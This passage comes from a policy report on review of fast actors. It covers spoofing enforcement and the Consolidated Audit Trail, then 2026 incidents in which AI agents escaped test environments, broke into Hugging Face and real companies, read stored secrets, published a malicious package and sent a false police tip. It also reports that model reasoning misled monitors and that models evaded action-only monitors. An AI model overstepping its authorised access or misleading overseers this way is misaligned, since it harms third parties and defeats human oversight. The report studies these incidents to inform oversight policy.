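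Prosecutors also could not be sure of winning. The only criminal spoofing trial of 2018 ended in an acquittal, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review*. Appeals court rulings have since made convictions easier. Kobre's *Spoofing Market Manipulation Cases Set Stage for More Enforcement* describes three decisions that mostly favoured the government.

A good test of whether prosecutions reduced spoofing would compare, before and after the first convictions, how often traders placed large orders, traded in the opposite direction and then cancelled the large orders. It would need confidential records that identify each account, and a similar comparison market without prosecutions. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

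### The records that late review needs

Investigators who start work years later depend on records. For American shares and share options, the main source is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database meant to track every order from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled.

Before the consolidated audit trail existed, each exchange kept its own records, often in different formats. After the 2010 flash crash, SEC staff had to combine four sets of data containing more than 5.3 billion records. According to the Federal Register, they needed nearly five months to rebuild that day's share orders, and the result covered only about 90% of the activity. The CFTC had finished the same work for the E-mini by early July, partly because the contract traded on a single exchange.

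The old records also generally identified the broker but not the customer. A manipulator who used five brokers looked like five unrelated traders, or couldn't be told apart from each broker's other customers. Investigators had to match three sets of data to find out who had traded and exactly when. This could take many months, and some investigators gave up on establishing the times.

The audit trail links these records. Suppose a customer sends an order to one broker, which passes it to a second, which splits it between two exchanges and later cancels half. Each firm reports its own step with an order number, and the audit trail joins the steps into a single history. A separate code shows which orders came from the same customer, even if they went through different brokers. An older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades, so it is of little help against spoofing, which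 relies on cancelled orders.

The SEC began work on the idea in 2009 and proposed the rule 20 days after the crash. SEC (2010) promised that regulators would be able to follow trading "in real time". The final rule let firms report by 8 a.m. the next trading day, so regulators can use the data to investigate trades but not to stop them as they happen.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposes the audit trail, with brokers reporting within two years of an approved plan |
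| July 2012 | SEC adopts the rule |
| November 2016 | SEC approves the exchanges' plan |
| July 2024 | Exchanges report that the system is complete |
| July 2025 | Appeals court strikes down the funding arrangement |
| March 2026 | SEC approves a two-year replacement |
| 20 November 2026 | SEC proposes to take over the system |

The official text of the rule appeared on 1 August 2012, the day Knight's software failed. The system took another 12 years to complete.

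The consolidated audit trail also cost far more than planned. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with an initial 2025 budget of more than $248 million. Trading had grown much faster than expected, and the system received 154 trillion records in 2024, about ten times the planned number. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

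The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court found the SEC's 2023 funding arrangement arbitrary because the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The court left the database intact (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The replacement divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (*SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Opponents challenged that too, and by May 2026 the court was considering whether to block the fees while it decided the case (SIFMA, *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC*, 2026). A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

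The SEC now wants to run the database itself and pay for it with money from Congress. The plan is meant to save more than $100 million a year (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. In an August letter, SEC chair Paul Atkins expected the transition to last until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Public funding would end the quarrel between exchanges and brokers, but the records would then depend on Congress passing a budget.

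Privacy has been the other main objection. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group that sued over the funding, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC has removed names, addresses and birth years, so investigators see only a code for each customer and must ask brokers who the customer is. This seems a reasonable compromise when investigators review trades long afterwards, because they can still find a suspicious pattern across several brokers before they need a name. Having to ask is a more serious drawback when they have one day to freeze an account.

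The proposed rule would also require firms to keep most of their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Races between trading firms end much sooner than that, so investigators would need the exchange's record, rather than the firms' own timestamps, to tell who acted first.

The audit trail does not cover futures, so even a perfect one would not have caught Sarao. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had his orders on file from the start. According to BloombergQuint, the agents and prosecutors were fairly naive about manipulation in electronic markets when he was arrested, which suggests that they lacked expertise more than data.

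### When late review can restrain a fast actor

Late review is most likely to work when the harm is limited or repairable, authorities can trace a party able to pay, and the enforcer is still strong enough to act. Citigroup's typing error of 2022 met all three conditions. The loss was limited, the bank could easily afford its fines, and the British regulators were as powerful two years later as when the error happened.

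Some harm cannot be repaired, even when the responsible party is known and can pay. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Victims knew whom to sue and could expect payment, because the Canadian government owned the manufacturer. Lawsuits could compensate families and give other manufacturers a reason to test their software, but they could not undo a dose delivered in an instant. If even one such accident is unacceptable, the machine itself has to be built to prevent it.

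American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over the NotPetya attack of 2017, but Russia does not hand over such suspects, and they could not have paid for the damage anyway. Sarao was easier to reach, but he had lost much of the money by the time the authorities tried to collect it.

An offender who expects to take control of the courts quickly also has little reason to fear penalties those courts might impose years later. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet and other military commanders overthrew the elected government within a day in September 1973. They then controlled the state that should have prosecuted them, and in 1978 they granted an amnesty for most crimes committed since the coup. British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998, and Chilean judges later brought charges, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

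## After-the-fact review of AI agents

AI agents have already broken into companies' systems, and the agents' developers usually found out days or months later. Most of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests or training, when models often run without the safeguards of the released product. These agents were trying to complete tasks their developers had set, whereas criminals directed the AI-run intrusions described earlier.

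### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of these events.

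| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the hacking tests, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and disconnect it |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
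| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intruder |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts another investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |

OpenAI detected the problem two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue. Its staff had also noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another, but the managers responsible for incidents did not understand what this meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Like Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, it was slower to decide and intervene than to detect the problem.

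Hugging Face also announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was the cause. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection three days later, when they found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An overseer who relies on such a tool has to consider whether the agents could interfere with it.

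### Incidents that Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to examine its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the models connected to the internet.

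The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The company had the same name as the fictional target.

In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs, and it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, including training and tests unrelated to hacking. It reported in September that this wider search had found no other case as serious.

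Each agent run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so closer monitoring by people, with a check every few hours, could have interrupted it. One harmful act was much quicker: Claude published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's security software removed the package automatically, months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. Only an automatic safeguard was likely to help in that case.

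The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that checks whether models are dangerous, had a similar problem in its own tests. It reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is.

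### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models on real websites, some belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and evading limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The company judged that the actions had minimal real-world impact.

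On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model wrote that it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so detectives did not spend time on it. The police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

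| Incident | Date of the act | Developer finds it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Three other Claude break-ins | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October |

Both companies published fairly soon after they understood what had happened. Most of the delay came before that, when nobody knew. The Hugging Face break-in came to light soonest, and it was the only one of these cases in which the victim had noticed an intruder.

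The companies responded much faster than governments did. OpenAI shut down nearly all work with the research model's family within three days of connecting the model to the break-in. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In October it cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

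Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in.

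### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines in days for these reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
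|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | The AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Deaths | 10 days | The AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The AI Office |
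| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53 | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The code also requires a progress report at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty, with similar deadlines, for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants.

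All these periods start when the developer learns of the incident or decides that it has occurred. Under the code, a five-day period for the Hugging Face break-in would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement, to 25 July. For Anthropic's January incident, the period would not have started until August, so the company could have met every deadline even though the victim had gone seven months without a warning.

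A deadline for searching test records would address this better. If developers had been required to search the records of every hacking test within a week, Anthropic should have found the January incident by early February. Such a rule would cost more than a duty to report, but only the developer has these records.

Some of the known cases may also fall outside the American laws. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that injure or kill someone, or that result from a catastrophic risk, defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. The false tip almost certainly does not, so the public knows about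 it only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

Narrow definitions keep an agency from receiving thousands of trivial reports, a danger with cyber incidents. But minor cases can reveal a fault before it does serious harm, as Knight Capital's $7.5 million loss did in 2011. A short monthly list of near misses would let an agency see minor cases without requiring an emergency report for each.

The penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

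### What the European Commission can order

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. For a company with many European customers, a withdrawal could cost far more than a fine.

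The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue these powers do not reach the incidents of 2026. The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened during pre-release tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face incident.

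The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which seems to describe something a company does deliberately. Although the agents reached the real world, an agent's escape from a laboratory fits this definition poorly.

The Commission could also point to a recital in the Act that calls for measures throughout a model's life, and to the code of practice, which also covers risks before release. It could treat poor containment during testing as evidence that a developer manages the risks of its released models badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025 when it sent the false tip, so the exemption protects that case least, although the tip did hardly any harm. The timing of the Hugging Face break-in could also be a problem, because it happened three weeks before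 the Commission's enforcement powers began.

A research exemption makes sense for experiments whose failures stay in the laboratory, but much less for hacking tests, in which developers remove safeguards from models whose abilities they do not yet know. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest when a model is most likely to do something its developer did not expect.

### Why penalties for people may fail with agents

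Legal scholar Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines AI agents through the economics of delegation. An owner who hires a manager usually knows less than the manager about what is going on, must leave some decisions to the manager, and cannot be sure the manager is loyal. Owners respond by monitoring managers, enforcing penalties, and offering incentives such as bonuses.

Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret and act faster and at a larger scale than any employee could. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes a similar argument about finance. Regulators rely on bankers wanting to keep their bonuses and stay out of prison, but neither incentive applies to a trading program.

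A human security tester who attacks the wrong company may lose their job or face prosecution, so a sensible tester checks which systems the client has authorised them to test. In the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether the attack was allowed. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear instruction might therefore have prevented the break-ins, even though the threat of punishment could not.

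### Penalties for developers and deployers

The simplest reply to Kolt and Danielsson is that nobody needs to punish the agent, because people decide how to train it, what access to give it and whether to stop a test after an alarm. Deterrence theory applies to those decisions much as it does to a broker's decision to install a limit. OpenAI, for example, had ten days between the alert on 27 June and the resumption of tests on 7 July, which is plenty of time for someone to consider the risk of a fine. Kolt also favours liability, along with better ways to see what agents do.

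Courts have tended to reject companies' attempts to blame their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". In California, a statute in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

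The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to show that the software was defective but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on ordinary national law.

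Liability still depends on a victim who knows what happened. The two organisations Anthropic contacted in July could not have sued it earlier, because they did not know anyone had broken in. In such cases the probability of a penalty, *p*, depends largely on how hard the developer searches its own records and whether it reports what it finds. A heavy fine for every incident would give the developer a reason not to look. Regulators could avoid this by treating prompt disclosure leniently and reserving the largest fines for companies that conceal incidents or fail to search for them.

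Responsibility may also be hard to divide. Anthropic wrote the instructions in its tests, Irregular built the environment, and neither knew about the open connection. Anthropic approached the repairs as if it were solely responsible. A court asked to award damages would have to decide how much each company should pay, and the evidence would again come mostly from those companies.

The other reply is that a developer can change an agent directly. Retraining a model changes every copy the developer runs, whereas fining one trader doesn't change the others. The developer can also withdraw the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its files, though it didn't find and shut down one last version until 29 July.

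Retraining has had only partial success so far. Anthropic built an artificial version of a hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic found no single cause of the behaviour and warns that the results may not carry over to real systems. A 30% rate is still far too high for software that may run thousands of times, although a reduction of that size would be impressive for a criminal justice programme. A developer also cannot withdraw an open model that other people have already downloaded.

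### Finding an incident in the logs

Any review of an agent starts with a record of what it did. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, by which time a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence. The code of practice sets a five-year minimum for keeping records of serious incidents, but that helps only after someone has recognised the incident.

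Checking a random sample works badly when incidents are rare. Suppose a reviewer reads a share *s* of all runs, and *k* of the runs contain a break-in. The chance of reading at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in. A reviewer who read 1% of the runs, or about 1,400, would have had a 6% chance of finding a break-in. To have an even chance, the reviewer would have needed to read more than 15,000.

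Developers therefore have to search everything by machine. In Anthropic's wider search, software first narrowed the 481 million records to 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 380 working years. This is a sensible use of AI, but the reviewing model may share the weaknesses of the model under review, so people should at least test it on known incidents. Anthropic's search found the four known break-ins again.

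### Tracing an action to an agent

The person affected by an agent's action usually cannot tell who is behind it. Claude left the name and contact fields blank in the Philadelphia tip, so the police could not trace it to Anthropic. Without Anthropic's own records, the tip would still have looked like ordinary spam.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for AI agents, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier might show a website that its visitor is an AI agent, which model it uses and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The website's operator could then refuse the visit or complain the same day. The Consolidated Audit Trail, which records share orders, similarly gives each customer a code, but only regulators can look up its records.

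Identifiers would have worked well for the false tip, because Claude was using an ordinary public form. They help less against an agent that breaks in with someone else's password, which appears under the password owner's name. Criminals will also not label their agents. Websites could require identification for sensitive actions, but this would also turn away people with good reason to stay anonymous, including witnesses to a murder.

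### Reading an agent's reasoning

Logs record what an agent did but often not why. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and reviewers can use this reasoning much as they would an employee's notes. It could also be evidence in court. A spoofing case, for example, depends on what the trader intended, and an AI trading agent's written reasoning might be the best available evidence of its purpose.

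A model's written reasoning can mislead reviewers. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, a claim that appeared repeatedly in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

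Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but the written reasoning misled them too. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's account that nothing was real. Questioning the model afterwards was also unreliable. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply.

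Models' visible reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where models were told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions. AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

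Reviewers can still compare what a model wrote with what it did, and rerun the episode with one fact changed. Anthropic did this for three incidents, which took more than a month with full access to the models. A court or regulator could hardly do the same from a printed transcript, so it would need access to the model and someone who knows how to test it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

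Both companies have begun to give access to outsiders who can do this kind of work. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. According to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), their findings came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. In September Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, provided access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information.

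More lasting arrangements followed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

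Some redaction is reasonable, because a full account of a break-in could help someone repeat it or expose the victim's weaknesses. But a company may also use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing fact. Evaluators could make this less likely by stating how much the company removed and why, and by giving the complete report to a regulator. A delay is harder to justify when other developers may be running the same faulty tests. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, so if OpenAI had waited a month, Anthropic might have started a month later.

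METR has less power over Anthropic than bank examiners have over a bank. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot send them away. METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot stop a test, and its access depends on an agreement with the company. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had the power to order changes and still acted too late. An evaluator inside the company can detect problems much sooner, but someone with the authority to act still has to do so.

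## Stop mechanisms and advance limits for AI agents

A company could control an AI agent by having a person approve each action before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Nobody has to predict what might go wrong, because the reviewer judges each action individually. The drawback is that this takes many reviewers.

### How many reviewers full approval needs

If an agent takes *a* actions an hour and a careful check takes *m* minutes, the number of full-time reviewers is

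*R* = *a* × *m* / 60

Suppose an agent acts every 30 seconds and a reviewer takes five minutes to check each action. Checking every action then requires ten reviewers. A company with 50 such agents needs 500 reviewers, or 1,500 if the agents work around the clock and the reviewers work eight-hour shifts.

Ten reviewers help only if the agent can do other work while it waits. If each action depends on the one before, the agent has to stop for every check, and one reviewer can keep up. But each action then takes five and a half minutes instead of half a minute, so the agent completes about 11 an hour instead of 120, which is slow enough that the reviewer could often do the job without the agent.

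Reviewers could also check faster, and at ten seconds per action one person could cover three agents. But such quick checks may do little good, as the case of the Citigroup trader who clicked through 711 warnings shows.

Many users stop approving an AI agent's actions one by one as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks permission for each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching. They may be, but they interrupted most often to supply technical details or corrections, so the figures are little evidence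 of whether users would catch a dangerous action. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute can miss all of it.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her 30 June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that relying on a person to approve every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to a degree that fits its risks and autonomy. They must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and use a stop button to halt it in a safe state. Two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it only in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and the law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

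These requirements apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Many agents will not be covered because they do not count as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* also points out that the provider must design and describe oversight measures, but that the law does not clearly oblige the company using the system to implement them. That company could have a working stop button but only one employee watching 50 agents. That employee would not know when to press it, a problem Wiener described in 1960.

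### Four alternatives to approving everything

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who controls it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending or permission limit | The agent attempts something beyond the limit | The user or employer sets it, and a bank or computer system applies it | The harmful action stays within the limit |
| Approval or delay for irreversible acts | Software classifies an action as irreversible | The user or employer | The software misclassifies the action, or the reviewer doesn't look |
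| Cutting off access | An alarm or a person's decision | The employer, the developer, or the bank or website the agent is using | Nobody notices in time, or the agent has another way in |
| Market-wide halt | A large price move, or a finding that AI trading is faulty | Exchanges and regulators | It comes too late, or stops sound trading too |

### Spending limits in payment schemes

Payment companies have done the most to set limits on agents, because money is easy to count. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in 2025, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that it lets agents complete purchases even when the shopper isn't directly involved. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes the chain of signed records, called mandates, that the protocol relies on.

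Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most $120. An intent mandate records the request and its limit, a cart mandate records what the agent put in the basket, and a payment mandate records the charge. If the basket comes to $150, software can compare the mandates and refuse the payment. The payment for a $110 pair in the wrong size would still go through. The mandates limit how much money a mistake can lose and prove what the customer authorised, but they cannot show that the agent chose well.

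Mastercard is working with Google on a tamper-resistant record of the customer's instructions, which shops and banks could consult in a dispute. Without such a record, a shop would have trouble telling an agent's error from a customer's change of mind. The law is less developed than the technology. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability among the main unsettled issues, and Britain's finance ministry plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents.

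Visa's scheme combines a spending limit with a list of approved merchants, and the permission lasts until the customer withdraws it, according to CoinGecko. In the early rollout the customer also approves each purchase, but Visa expects to relax this requirement as trust grows. It is reasonable to start with approvals and loosen them once the error rate is known. Claude Code's users also loosened their approvals, but probably few of them measured the error rate first.

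A limit on each payment is weak if the agent can pay repeatedly. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to keep ordering dog food but spend no more than $80 a month. If the system checks only that each payment is below $80, the agent could buy ten $40 bags. Somebody has to keep a running total, which Liquidnet failed to do for its customers' orders. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, has drafted a shared service for registering and checking such instructions over time. If the agent can use two cards from different networks, the total is correct only if both networks report to the same place.

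Limits on what an agent may do are harder to write than limits on what it may spend. A company can forbid an agent from opening certain files or contacting outside computers, but it can't list every harmful use of the files and computers that the agent needs. It also has to test that these restrictions are in place. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real companies through an internet connection that was not supposed to exist.

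### Holding back irreversible acts

Approval takes much less reviewer time if it is required only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents using its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, the agent in the example would need approval about once an hour. One reviewer could then cover 12 such agents, whereas approving every action would take about ten reviewers per agent.

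This estimate is probably too favourable for many businesses. Claude classified each action without seeing the full sequence around it. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so an agent half of whose actions are such emails would still need five reviewers.

A company can delay such actions instead of requiring approval. An agent's email might go out after an hour unless somebody cancels it. This lets work continue while the reviewer is at lunch, but actions also go ahead if nobody has reviewed them. A delay suits ordinary emails and refunds, but an agent should need explicit approval to delete the only copy of a database.

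Both versions depend on recognising an irreversible action beforehand. Publishing a software package can be irreversible even though a developer can take it down in seconds. Claude published a malicious package in a test, and 15 systems ran it before a registry removed it. Reversibility depends on whether other people will act on something before its author withdraws it, and the agent's own computer may hold no information about that.

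### Cutting off an agent's access

A kill switch for an agent must stop the program, cancel the actions already waiting to run, and withdraw the passwords and payment permissions the agent holds. A customer can withdraw the agent's permission to make Visa payments, an employer can close its accounts, and a website can block it. The developer can suspend the model for everyone at once, unless it is an open model that people run on their own computers.

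An automatic switch also needs a trigger specified in advance and a safe state to return to, and *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether agents will always have either. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database and has transferred half of them when an alarm stops it. Neither database is complete, and doctors may be worse off than if the agent had finished. A hospital that has not planned for this will hesitate to use the switch, as Knight's staff hesitated to disconnect SMARS.

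Agents can also start other agents. If one agent has given three others their own passwords, stopping the first leaves the other three running. The employer can prevent this by issuing passwords that expire after ten minutes unless a control system renews them. Staff can then stop the whole group by ending the renewals. All four agents lose access within ten minutes, even if nobody has a list of them. The arrangement also works if the control system breaks down, because all the agents then stop by default, including any that were working properly.

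An agent can still do a great deal in ten minutes, so a kill switch works best together with a limit on what the agent can spend or do.

### Market-wide halts for faulty AI trading

Breeden asked in her speech whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. The Bank of England is exploring the idea but has not proposed a rule. In January, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

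Existing market circuit breakers respond to a fall in prices, so they would also halt trading in a crash caused by AI. But they can't keep faulty agents out when trading resumes. In the flash crash of 2010, the selling program carried on after the five-second pause, and the market recovered because other traders were willing to buy. If most of those traders had relied on the same faulty model as the seller, the pause would have achieved little.

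To halt AI trading selectively, a regulator would have to distinguish one model's orders from another's, so firms would need to label them. The regulator would then have minutes to decide whether the model was faulty or had reacted correctly to bad news. A wrong decision would be expensive, because suspending AI sellers also suspends AI buyers. Agents that anticipated the halt might also rush to sell before it, which is known as the magnet effect. An automatic price trigger avoids the need to judge the model before halting trading, and regulators could use the pause to find and suspend the faulty agents one firm at a time.

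### Whether trading agents follow one another

How much markets need such a halt depends on whether AI agents make the same trades at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of selling after a piece of news. If they decide independently, about 50 will sell, and almost never more than 80. If they all run on one model that gives them the same answer, usually none will sell, but one time in 20 all 1,000 will. An average of 50 sell in both cases, and the second market is calmer on most days.

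In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and the economist Andreas Uthemann say they expect this pattern. They note that financial firms buy AI from the same few suppliers, train it on overlapping data and give it similar goals. In their view, AI will smooth out small fluctuations but make extreme ones more likely, and crises that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

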